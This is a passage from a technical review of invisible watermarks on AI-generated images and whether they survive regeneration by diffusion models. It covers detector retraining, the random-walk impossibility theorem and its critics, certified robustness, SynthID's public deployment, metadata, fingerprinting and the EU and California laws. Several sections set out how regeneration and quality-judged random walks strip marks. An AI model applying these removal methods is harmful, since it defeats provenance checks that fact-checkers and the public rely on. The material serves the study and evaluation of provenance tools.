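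How much can a better detector recover from an old mark? Bistroń and Piotrowski tested a closely related case. They froze an encoder that had never trained on damaged images and retrained only the detector, using real compression. Starting with a 64-bit payload, they measured the share of bits that each detector read wrongly:

| Damage | Original detector | Trained on H.264 video compression | Trained on JPEG |
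|---|---|---|---|
| Light H.264 compression | 10.9% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 28.8% | 37.2% | 39.5% |

Both retrained detectors did worse on the compression they had trained on. Bistroń and Piotrowski attribute this to the frozen encoder, which never learned to put the payload where compression would spare it, so the detector had nothing to recover. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original detector read 89% of the bits correctly after light H.264 compression. Much of the information was still there, and the retrained detector had become worse at reading it. Bistroń and Piotrowski also suggest that an unlearnable part of the training pulls the network in unhelpful directions, which fits the results better.

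Retraining only the detector worked better for Video Seal, a video watermark. Bistroń and Piotrowski note that it made the watermark easier to read after H.264 compression. Unlike in their own system, Video Seal's encoder and detector had already been trained together on damaged images, so its marks were presumably better able to survive damage.

A more careful detector can find some starting-noise marks more reliably without any training. ROAR, a method by Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), estimates the starting noise by inversion, generates the picture again from that estimate, and adjusts the estimate over 20 rounds to bring the two pictures closer. It works with existing marks such as Tree-Ring. Across nine ordinary distortions, it raised Tree-Ring's average detection rate to 100%, from between 84% and 88%. The marks were still detectable after noising and denoising at low strengths,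 but detection declined at higher strengths, which also changed the pictures a great deal. Each check takes considerably more computation than standard inversion, so the method would suit checking a disputed picture better than screening a whole platform.

Updating a detector can't help once the watermark's information is gone from the image, which may be why Wu and colleagues gained so little from retraining decoders on images from FLUX.1 Kontext. A company therefore has good reason to fix weaknesses in the encoder before it marks many images.

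### What regenerators have in common

Training need not cover every regenerator if they all tend to preserve the same features. People who edit a picture usually want to keep most of its layout, lighting and large shapes, which are also the features denoisers preserve best. A watermark that affects these broad features could then survive models its designers never tested.

VINE-B is good evidence that a watermark can survive regenerators it was not trained on. It trained on blurring and not on any diffusion model, yet its detector found 91% of the marks after random-noise regeneration and 81% after UltraEdit. SERUM, a very different design, also transferred well to many regenerators, though it has the advantage that its pattern is placed in the starting noise and so influences the image's layout.

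Both struggled with image-to-video generation, so the shared tendency has exceptions that blurring doesn't imitate. Developers could add simulated movement to the training, but new kinds of generator may bring other exceptions. UltraEdit, which follows instructions more closely than the other two global editors in W-Bench, also removed more of the marks. If better editors redraw large features more readily when asked, the shared tendency will weaken.

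SpecGuard doesn't fit this explanation. Alam and colleagues put its payload in the finest detail of the image, where VINE's frequency experiment suggests a mark should be most fragile. The two training penalties they write out compare the marked image with the original and the decoded payload with the embedded one, and neither includes a transformation. If another group reproduced SpecGuard's high reported detection after regeneration, that would weaken the case for both broad patterns and training on damaged images.

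### A fair test on unfamiliar regenerators

A watermark's designers can call a test "unseen" even if it changes only the strength of a transformation used in training. Bistroń and Piotrowski instead propose three labels, for transformations that were absent from training, present at similar settings, or present only at other settings. For regeneration, the labels should also reflect how models are related. For example, InstructPix2Pix and MagicBrush share most of their development, and many generators use the same autoencoder.

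The cleanest test would fix the encoder, detector and threshold before choosing the regenerators. Some regenerators should be newer than the watermark, because images already online can be regenerated by models released after they were marked. The threshold should also stay the same for every transformation. Kociszewski and colleagues set a separate threshold for each transformation in their tests of ordinary damage, but a deployed detector has to use a single threshold because the picture's history is unknown. Testers should also regenerate unmarked pictures to check whether a new model's output triggers false alarms.

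A test of whether training helped needs a second version of the watermark with the same visibility and payload but without that training. Otherwise, any improvement could come from a stronger mark rather than from better training, as in the comparison between VINE-B and VINE-R.

The results should include how much each test damages the picture, but PSNR alone is a poor guide to how hard a test is. In Bistroń and Piotrowski's system, darkening a picture and cropping it to half its area both gave a PSNR of about 12.2 decibels, but the detector misread 0.01% of the bits after darkening and 49% after cropping. It would help to add a perceptual measure or human ratings, and to report the result for each regenerator separately.

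The number of regenerators matters more than most evaluations allow for. A thousand more pictures from the same model give a more precise figure for that model and reveal nothing about the next one. Suppose testers draw regenerators at random from a large pool and a mark survives all of them. With 95% confidence, they can then rule out that it fails against more than a certain share of the pool:

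| Regenerators tested, all survived | Largest share it could still fail against |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 30 | 10% |

Real tests do worse than this, because researchers pick models that are easy to obtain and often closely related. Four of SERUM's seven settings, for example, are variations of noising and denoising, so the seven cover only four distinct kinds of processing.

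## Whether any watermark can survive every change that keeps the image good

Tests can't cover every regenerator, so some researchers have tried to prove results that apply to all of them. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The theorem applies to text as well as images, and it holds even if the detector is secret and the attacker doesn't know which watermark is in use.

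### The two assumptions

First, the theorem assumes that the attacker can judge whether an output is still good. A quality function scores how well an output answers its prompt, and the attacker can look up the score of any output. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking work is usually easier than producing it, and that a model that can generate good outputs should also be able to grade them.

Second, the attacker can make small random changes that often keep the output good. The attack can still work if many changes fail, because the attacker can discard bad results and try again. But a long enough series of successful changes must be able to lead from any good output to any other.

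Zhang and colleagues defend the second assumption by pointing out that watermarks also depend on a prompt having many good outputs. If there were only one, the generator would have no freedom to mark it. But many good outputs can exist without small steps connecting them, as critics later argued.

### A walk among good pictures

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a living room. Ten details, such as the lamp and the curtains, can each take one of two forms, and all 1,024 combinations look equally good. The provider's secret key specifies one form for each detail. The generator draws all ten details in those forms, and the detector flags any picture that matches the key on at least nine details. A picture made without the key would be flagged under 11 of the 1,024 possible keys, so the false alarm rate is 1.07%.

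Someone without the key can still remove the mark:

1. Pick a detail at random and redraw it in one of its two forms, also at random.
2. Compare the result with the original picture. If it is worse, discard it and try again.
3. Repeat from the new picture.

| Accepted redraws | Chance that the detector still flags the picture |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 1.2% |
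| No limit | 1.07% |

Once the walk has redrawn every detail at least once, the picture is the result of random choices that don't depend on the key. The attacker can do this without learning what pattern the detector checks for.

The general proof has the same structure. The accepted changes form a random walk through the good outputs. After enough steps, the chance of being at any particular output settles to a value that doesn't depend on where the walk began. That value depends on the changes and the judge, but not on the key, which the provider drew separately. The detector therefore flags the final output about as rarely as it flags unmarked ones.

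The false alarm rate sets the attacker's highest possible success rate. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a complete walk removes the mark about 99.9% of the time, and the provider could lower that figure only by accepting more false alarms. The main version of the theorem guarantees about half that success rate, because it assumes a connected network only when the starting output has at least median quality. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the guaranteed success rate is about 45%. Extending the assumption to lower-quality starting points raises it to close to 90%.

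### How long the walk takes

The mixing time is the number of steps the walk needs to come within a chosen distance δ of its final chances. Zhang and colleagues use a standard upper limit:

mixing time ≤ constant × 1/(1 − g) × ln(1/(π · δ))

Here π is the final chance of the least likely output, and g, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the starting point stops affecting where the walk is. In the living-room example, g is 0.9 and π is 1/1,024. With δ at 1%, the formula gives about 115 steps, ignoring the constant. If g were 0.9999, the number would be a thousand times larger. If half of the attempted changes spoil the picture and are rejected, the attacker needs about twice as many attempts.

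Nobody can calculate g for real images because the network of possible pictures is far too large. The theorem shows that the work grows in proportion to the mixing time, but it doesn't show that the mixing time is short.

The walk can also get stuck. Suppose the lamp casts a shadow, and the picture looks wrong unless the two match. The judge rejects every picture in which only one has moved, so a walk that redraws one detail at a time never moves the lamp, though a model that redraws both together could. A mark that ties distant parts of a picture together might therefore survive many small repairs but fail when a model redraws the whole scene.

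### Good pictures and similar pictures

The bounds on faint marks by Zhao and colleagues and by Saberi and colleagues need only one round of noise and no judge of image quality, but they barely apply to marks such as Tree-Ring that alter the whole image. The random-walk theorem covers marks of any size, but its attack needs many steps and a reliable judge, and it may change the picture.

Zhang and colleagues define quality as how well the output fits the prompt, not how closely it resembles the marked original. They justify this by arguing that someone spreading disinformation wants a convincing picture of an event and doesn't care about the details. They also accept that some marks may be impossible to remove without changing the details that carry them.

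A person who sharpens a family photograph wants the same photograph back, and the proof doesn't cover that requirement. Suppose the judge in the living-room example also requires at least nine of the ten details to stay the same. Every acceptable picture then matches the key in at least nine details, so the detector flags them all, no matter how many steps the walk takes. The proof fails because the set of acceptable pictures now depends on the marked original, and therefore on the key. So the theorem doesn't rule out a mark that survives every faithful regeneration, as long as the mark is large enough that the bounds on faint marks don't apply.

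Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help the attacker more than the defender. In their thought experiment, a user adds an arbitrary numerical condition to a prompt, chosen so that only about one good output satisfies it. A generator that could follow this prompt would have no choice of outputs left, and so no way to embed a watermark, though the models of 2023 could not follow such a prompt.

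### The image experiment

Most of the paper's experiments concern text, but one tests two image watermarks, Stable Signature and the post-hoc mark that Stable Diffusion used by default. Zhang and colleagues generated 200 images from randomly chosen prompts and kept those whose watermark the detector recognised clearly, which were 141 images for the default mark and all of them for Stable Signature.

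At each step, a second diffusion model repainted a small random square, and a model trained on human preferences accepted or rejected the result. After 100 accepted steps, GPT-4 compared the altered image with the original. It gave +1 if it strongly preferred the altered image, −1 if it strongly preferred the original, and 0 otherwise. The p-value is the chance that an unmarked image would match the watermark at least as well as the tested image does.

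| Watermark | Average p-value before | Average p-value after | Average GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 0.000006 | 0.059 | −0.088 |
| Stable Diffusion's default | 0.000018 | 0.206 | −0.138 |

The marks became much weaker and the pictures only slightly worse. But an average p-value doesn't show how many marks disappeared. Unmarked images should have an average p-value of about 0.5. If every mark had either survived intact or vanished, the two averages would imply that about 12% of the Stable Signature marks and 41% of the default ones were gone. If all the marks had weakened by a similar amount, a strict detector would have missed nearly all of them. In either case, the walks had not run long enough to make the images indistinguishable from unmarked ones.

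The choice of marks also limits what the result shows, because ordinary regeneration already removes both in a single pass. A test on Tree-Ring or Gaussian Shading would have shown whether the walk can remove marks that the older bounds don't cover.

The repainting model was also almost as capable as the generators that made the images, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the image results preliminary. Someone with such a model could make a new picture instead. The researchers did not check for this problem in the image experiment, but they did in the text experiment, where they had the weaker helper model write 40 texts on its own. GPT-4 judged all of them much worse than the watermarked ones, so the walk had achieved something the helper could not do alone.

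### The reply from text watermarks

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on text in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. They used three watermarks (KGW, SIR and Adaptive) and seven ways of changing a passage, from swapping single words to paraphrasing the whole document.

To test whether the walk mixes, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them repeatedly, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. It identified the right answer in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the remaining 53. Passing only the hard cases to stronger models favours a high score, but even the first model scored far above the 50% expected by chance. The walks ran for up to 1,000 steps when changing single words and up to 100 when changing whole documents.

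The team tested the automated judges against human ratings of 795 altered texts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, reached an F1 score of 77.4%. During a long walk, damage builds up if the judge accepts bad changes. Rejecting good changes slows the walk down.

The team then ran the full attack. It removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases on average. Human reviewers found that many of these texts had become worse, which brought the success rate down to 10.5%. The results differed considerably between watermarks:

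| Text watermark | Removed, average of seven methods | Removed with quality kept | Best single method, quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 10% | 4% | 18% |
| KGW | 24% | 10% | 23% |
| SIR | 44% | 17% | 49% |

The reviewers were ten volunteers, who saw at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and method, so the figures in the last column are rough.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether the good outputs are connected, meaning that small edits can lead from any one to any other without passing through a bad one. They imagine turning the story of *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits. Somewhere on the way, the text would probably become an incoherent mixture that a strict judge would reject.

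None of this evidence concerns images, and the mixing result carries over least well. Complete mixing is enough to remove a mark, but it isn't necessary. In about a quarter of the attacks, the text lost its watermark but kept traces of its origin. This is especially clear with regenerated images, since a single pass can erase a faint mark and leave the picture recognisable. Slow mixing might protect starting-noise marks better, because they partly depend on the layout that makes a picture recognisable.

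The doubts about quality judges may carry over better to images, since automatic measures of image quality often give conflicting results. A person can spot a badly damaged picture at a glance, but would have to look at hundreds of candidates for a single walk. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better models could make more reliable judges, and the models they tested date from early 2025 or before. Islands may be less of an obstacle for images, because a diffusion model can redraw a large area coherently in one step.

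### A limit counted in bits

Three of the researchers behind the random-walk theorem later looked for a limit that doesn't depend on a judge or a random walk. In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) treat a watermark as a string of bits and ask how many can change before detection becomes impossible.

Their proof replaces every bit of a marked string with a fair coin flip. This changes about half of the bits and makes the string completely random. A detector robust to that much damage has to flag the result, but then it can't have a low false alarm rate, because an unmarked output might also look like a random string.

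No watermark of this kind can therefore be guaranteed to survive independent changes to more than half of its bits. If each symbol has q possible values instead of two, the limit is a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols. Francati and colleagues also construct a code that works at any rate of changes below the limit, so no stricter limit holds in this model. Gaussian Shading's majority vote comes fairly close to this limit.

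They then tested Gunn and colleagues' pseudorandom-code watermark. Cropping and resizing an image flipped about half of the signs that the detector recovered, and the decoder consistently failed, although the picture looked intact. An ordinary edit therefore reached the theoretical limit, but this doesn't prove that the mark was unrecoverable. A crop moves the signs to new positions, whereas in the theorem they are replaced with random ones, so a detector that first realigned the image might still read some of them.

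### Guarantees for a limited class of changes

A designer can avoid these impossibility results by making a weaker guarantee. The guarantee in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* covers only changes up to a distance R. It comes from randomised smoothing, which *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) describes as suitable for many kinds of classifier and for large models.

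The detector makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, reads the payload from every copy and takes the median bit accuracy. The noise hides small differences between the image before and after someone alters it. The bounds on faint marks also rely on noise hiding a small difference, but here the detector adds the noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least 84% of the noisy copies pass the threshold, the median will still pass after any change smaller than σ.

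The guaranteed distance is short. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* uses 10,000 copies, a σ of 0.1 and a confidence level of 99.9%. These settings could not certify an R above about 0.32, even if the decoder read every copy perfectly. Regeneration at a PSNR of 26 decibels would move the paper's images, which are 128 by 128 pixels with values from 0 to 1, by about 11, or roughly 35 times that limit. Using a million copies would raise the limit only to about 0.43. Stronger noise would also raise it, but in the paper's tests, too much noise weakened the guarantee because the decoder started to misread the payload.

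Smoothing can still help beyond the guaranteed distance. When the team reduced JPEG quality from 99 to 20, the ordinary detector's miss rate rose to 25%, while the smoothed detector's stayed close to zero.

The inequality that Yeh and colleagues derived for starting-noise marks also gives a guarantee. A mark remains detectable after any edit whose stretching factor is at most

R / (L_generation · L_inversion · r) − 1

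where R is now the detector's threshold for the recovered pattern. Leaving an image unchanged has a stretching factor of 1, so the fraction must be at least 2 before the formula guarantees anything at all. A generator that amplified differences less would improve the guarantee, but Yeh and colleagues note that its pictures would be less varied.

*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* gives a different guarantee for another mark in the starting noise. For a given size of change to the latent, no efficient attacker does noticeably better at removing the mark than someone who adds random noise about 1.41 times as strong. This holds even if the attacker can study many marked images and send the detector a batch of queries before receiving the image to be altered. The scheme uses a new secret transformation for each image, so what the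 attacker learns from earlier queries doesn't expose the next mark.

This protects against clever attacks, but enough random noise can still remove the mark. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who chooses each query after seeing the answer to the last one. It holds only if the change to the latent is limited in size, whereas regeneration can greatly alter the recovered noise while the picture still looks good.

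A watermark described as "certified" isn't always guaranteed to survive. *Luminark* (2026) calls its own watermark probabilistically certified, and also calls four older methods "certified", including DwtDctSvd, which regeneration almost completely removed in 2023. The paper's robustness tests cover nine ordinary transformations, such as cropping and sharpening, but not regeneration.

### What "impossible" means in practice

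The random-walk theorem means that no watermark is safe from someone with unlimited attempts, a perfect judge of quality and no need to keep the original picture. It doesn't give the time or computation needed for removal. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' tests, one method of paraphrasing whole documents took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for a walk of 100 steps. By contrast, *Disappearing Ink* (2025) applied a similar argument to watermarks in program code and estimated that removing them takes much less computation than generating the code.

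Some watermarks are also harder to remove than others. StegaStamp, for example, takes much more noise to remove than fainter marks do. Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI-generated material out of training data and making misinformation more expensive to produce.

Making a watermark harder to remove gives only limited protection, because anyone can instead make a comparable picture with a generator that adds no mark. For a generic scene, an open model may be good enough. But someone who needs one particular picture has to alter that picture, so a mark that can't be removed without visibly degrading the image gives much better protection than one that a single regeneration pass erases.

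## What deployed systems can conclude when a mark may be gone

Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on 7 October 2026. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes it as a standalone platform for identifying content made with Google's AI or its partners' tools. Google's count of marked items rose from 10 billion in May 2025 to over 100 billion a year later, according to PPC Land. By October 2026 it had passed 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The last two figures are less than five months apart, so companies were adding the mark to roughly half a billion items a day.

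Companies other than Google now use SynthID. OpenAI began adding it to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API in May 2026 (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). Nvidia uses it for videos from its Cosmos models. The public detector also recognises marks from Kakao, a South Korean internet company. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that support for Apple's marks is coming soon.

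*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) draws on Google's FAQ to explain the two answers the detector can give for an image. "Watermark detected" means that an AI model using SynthID probably made or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" means only that the detector found no confident signal. According to Google, an AI-made file might get the second answer because its generator didn't use SynthID at the time or because heavy modification degraded the mark.

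A negative result can also have other causes. Google warned in *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that some AI edits may be too small to label and detect, such as a change to the colour of a small flower in the background. PPC Land reports that Google deliberately leaves some images unmarked, such as logos in flat colours. Someone who uploads a picture and gets a negative result can't tell which of these explanations applies.

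### What outsiders have tested

Few independent tests have measured how well deployed watermarks survive regeneration. Google's published tests of SynthID-O cover everyday processing and give no detection rate after regeneration by diffusion models. Journalists and fact-checkers have examined the public detection tools, but mostly to check whether the results were right for particular pictures.

In one clear success from July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes found SynthID in a viral picture that seemed to show Senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed. The mark had survived screenshots on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. But a screenshot copies the pixels on the screen without a generative model redrawing them. Cases like this also reach the news because the mark was still there, so they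 can't show how often marks disappear.

Other checks exposed problems in the software around the detector. The Intercept (2026) repeatedly asked Google's Gemini chatbot about a photograph the White House had posted and got contradictory answers. A woman appeared to be crying in the photograph, but an earlier copy showed that she wasn't. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found a more consistent fault. Schenk took a photo and a video with a phone, made another of each with Gemini, and uploaded them in four separate chats, two starting with a real file and two with an AI-made file. Each time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second. Google fixed the fault that month. Until then, a user could have concluded that an edit had erased a mark when the chatbot was just repeating an earlier result.

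Nobody has published a proper regeneration test, and one obstacle is the number of images it would take. Estimating how many marks survive is feasible. If the true detection rate were 40%, a test on 100 marked images would usually give a result within ten percentage points of it. Measuring false alarms is much harder. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need to check about three million unmarked images without a single false alarm. Rijo reports that Google's users make one million checks a day in total, so the test would take as many checks as they make in three days. The public detector has daily limits, and its terms ban bulk checking by software.

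OpenAI is more open to outside testing. Since July 2026, developers have been able to run its checks through an API, so an outside group could test many more images, but only for OpenAI's own marks. OpenAI's public tool reports finding C2PA metadata, a SynthID watermark or no supported signal.

Even with more checks, outsiders would see only a yes-or-no answer, not the detector's score. A mark that narrowly passes the threshold gets the same answer as one that passes easily, so outsiders can't see it weakening until it fails. They also can't choose the false alarm rate, so they can't compare SynthID fairly with the marks in *WAVES* or W-Bench. The companies don't release an unmarked copy of each picture, so outsiders can't measure the perturbation size. Google can also change the detector at any time. A test that ran from September to November 2026 would have mixed results from at least two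 versions.

The companies have a reason for this secrecy. Someone trying to remove a mark could use a detector's scores as feedback, much as entrants in "Erasing the Invisible" could use the leaderboard. But an auditor could have private access to the scores and publish only the detection rates and a list of the models used for regeneration. The public would then know far more than it does now, with little loss of security.

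### What a missing mark is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how much a detector's answer should change someone's mind. All the rates in this example are invented. Suppose a fact-checker receives 10,000 pictures:

- 3,000 came from generators that add a watermark.
- 3,000 came from AI generators that don't.
- 4,000 are ordinary photographs.

The detector flags 99% of marked images that have not been regenerated and 40% of those that have. It wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked images, or 7 out of 7,000.

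If none of the pictures have been regenerated, the detector flags 2,970 marked pictures and 7 unmarked ones. A flagged picture has a 99.8% chance (2,970/2,977) of coming from a generator that adds watermarks. Of the 7,023 pictures the detector doesn't flag, only 30 came from such a generator.

Now suppose that all 10,000 pictures have been through regeneration. The detector flags 1,200 of the marked pictures and misses 1,800.

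| | Flagged: chance that a marking generator made it | Not flagged: chance that a marking generator made it | Not flagged: chance that any AI made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| No regeneration | 99.8% | 0.4% | 43% |
| Regeneration | 99.4% | 20% | 55% |

Regeneration makes detection rarer but hardly weakens a detected mark as evidence. After regeneration, the detector flags 40% of marked pictures and 0.1% of unmarked ones, so a flag is still 400 times as likely on a marked picture. But a negative result loses nearly all its value as evidence. If a fact-checker put the chance that AI made a picture at 60% before the check, a negative result after regeneration would lower it to 55%, which would rarely change a decision.

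Even without regeneration, the chance falls only to 43%, because half of the AI pictures never had a mark, and a more robust watermark would not help identify them.

A fact-checker usually doesn't know a picture's history. If people had regenerated a fifth of the marked pictures, the detector would catch 87% of all marked pictures and miss 384, about 360 of which would be regenerated ones. So if other evidence shows that a picture came from a marking generator, a missing mark suggests that the picture was altered later. Without such evidence, a missing mark suggests very little. Searching for an earlier copy may help more than running the detector again, since that copy may date from before the regeneration.

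The example also depends on the false alarm rate staying at 0.1%, including for unmarked pictures that someone has regenerated. Even that rate matters when marked pictures are rare. If only 100 of the 10,000 pictures were marked, and all 100 had been regenerated, about one flag in five would be wrong.

Google says in its FAQ that the detector can, in very rare cases, flag content that nobody watermarked. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector, which suggests it was at fault, though an editing app could also have added a mark without the politician knowing. Five images are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, but they show that a positive result alone shouldn't settle a serious accusation.

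A correct positive result also doesn't prove that AI generated the whole image. According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a detected mark means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of the image, so the image could be a real photograph that someone only retouched with that AI. Simons is less careful and writes that a SynthID mark almost guarantees that AI generated the file.

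If OpenAI's tool finds neither metadata nor a watermark in an image, OpenAI sensibly draws no definite conclusion about whether its tools made it. A platform that labelled such images "not AI" would give its users false assurance.

### Signed metadata

C2PA metadata is the most common backup, and it can hold much more detail than a watermark. In outline, it works like this:

1. The generator or editor writes a record of where the picture came from, such as the tool, the date and the changes made.
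2. The software computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the picture changes, and adds it to the record.
3. The company signs the record with a private cryptographic key.
4. A checker uses the matching public key to confirm the signature, computes the hash again and compares the two.

If both checks succeed, the record is authentic and nobody has altered the picture since the company signed it. This is stronger evidence than a watermark because a chance match is practically impossible.

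Regeneration produces a new file, and the old C2PA record doesn't carry over automatically. If someone copied it across, its hash wouldn't match the new picture and the check would fail. An editor that supports C2PA can write a new record that lists the original picture as a source, which keeps the history intact even after a complete change of style. An app that ignores C2PA loses the whole record even if it only sharpens the picture slightly. Whether the metadata survives therefore depends on how the software handles it, not on how faithfully the model redraws the picture.

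Much simpler operations can also remove the metadata record. OpenAI lists uploading, downloading, resizing, changing the file format and taking a screenshot. It added SynthID partly because a watermark can survive a screenshot and metadata can't. But regenerating the picture with an open model on a personal computer may remove both in one step.

A watermark can also help recover lost metadata. The provider stores the signed record in a database and puts its identifier in the watermark's payload. A checker reads the identifier and looks up the record. Reading the identifier requires more of the mark to survive than a yes-or-no verdict does. Gaussian Shading's mark, for example, usually stayed detectable after diffusion regeneration, but its detector could rarely read the whole payload.

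### Matching against stored fingerprints

A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from how an image looks. Similar images get similar codes. The provider stores the fingerprint of every image its generator makes, and later compares a suspect image's fingerprint with all the stored ones.

Fingerprinting adds nothing to the image, so there is no hidden signal for regeneration to erase. The fingerprint survives to the extent that the picture still looks the same. It is therefore a useful complement to a faint watermark, which can disappear from a copy that looks identical to people. A change of style or camera angle could also defeat the fingerprint.

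The drawback is that every stored picture adds another chance of a false match. Suppose two unrelated pictures match once in a billion comparisons. With a million pictures in the store, a search would return a false match about 0.1% of the time. With a billion pictures, the figure would be 63%, and with 180 billion, a search would return 180 false matches on average.

The provider can respond by demanding a closer match. For a 256-bit fingerprint whose bits agree by chance half the time, these are the thresholds that keep the chance of any false match in a search to about 0.1%:

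| Pictures in the store | Matching bits needed | Share of the fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 176 | 69% |
| 1 billion | 184 | 72% |
| 180 billion | 190 | 74% |

The threshold rises slowly with the size of the store, but a regenerated copy that keeps 180 of the 256 bits would still count as a match in the smallest store and a miss in the other two. Real stores do worse than this calculation suggests because it treats pictures as random strings, when in fact thousands of people ask for a sunset over the sea and get similar pictures.

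Fingerprint matching can also flag the wrong image. Suppose a newspaper photographer uses an AI editor to remove a speck of dust from a photograph, and the provider stores a fingerprint of the result. The original photograph looks almost the same, so it would match that fingerprint too, even though AI never altered it. A watermark doesn't cause this error, because the editor adds it only to the edited version.

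A match is therefore best treated as a lead. Someone can compare the two pictures and check the dates, which is practical for a disputed news photograph but hardly for everything on a large platform. The provider also has to keep a record of everything its users make. The method doesn't work for pictures from open models that people run themselves, because those pictures never enter such a record.

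### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable format, so that it can be detected as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Act doesn't name a kind of mark or set a minimum detection rate.

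As adopted in 2024, the Act applies Article 50 from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving more time to generators already on the market by that August date, so the deadline for an older system depends on the amended text. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU to comply with the Act.

The Commission also set up a voluntary code of practice on marking AI content, which companies can use to show that they comply. The first draft, from December 2025, called for several layers of marking, including signed metadata and hidden watermarks, on the grounds that no single technique was enough. The draft is not binding, and the final wording matters more. Using several layers is a reasonable response to regeneration only if at least one of them is likely to survive it.

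California's AI Transparency Act applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment delayed its start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, and offer a free tool that detects it. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible.

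Neither law mentions regeneration by name, and whether a mark must survive it probably depends on how heavy the regeneration is. Several published watermarks survive an autoencoder pass or light noising and denoising with little visible change to the picture. A company whose mark disappears in a single autoencoder pass would therefore struggle to argue that nothing better was feasible, or that its mark was extraordinarily difficult to remove. It would have a much better case if the mark failed only under heavy regeneration, or if it were asked for a guarantee against every future model, because nobody has shown how to build a mark that meets either standard. For regeneration between light and heavy, a regulator would have to decide whether a result from one research group counts as the "generally acknowledged" state of the art.

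California's law is also stricter about what the disclosure must contain. Where feasible, it must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. If a detector could still find the mark after regeneration but could not recover this information or the link to it, the mark would no longer meet that description.

The EU's rule has a gap because it exempts AI systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. An app that sharpens pictures could qualify, and so might not have to add its own mark. But if it redraws a picture through an autoencoder, it may erase the mark that another company was required to add. The text doesn't specify whether a picture has been "substantially" altered when every pixel is new but the scene is the same.

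California law addresses part of this problem. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms may not knowingly strip uploaded content of provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. A platform that deliberately deletes C2PA records would clearly break that rule, but one that runs every upload through an AI enhancer without testing its effect on hidden watermarks could say it didn't know the enhancer removed them.
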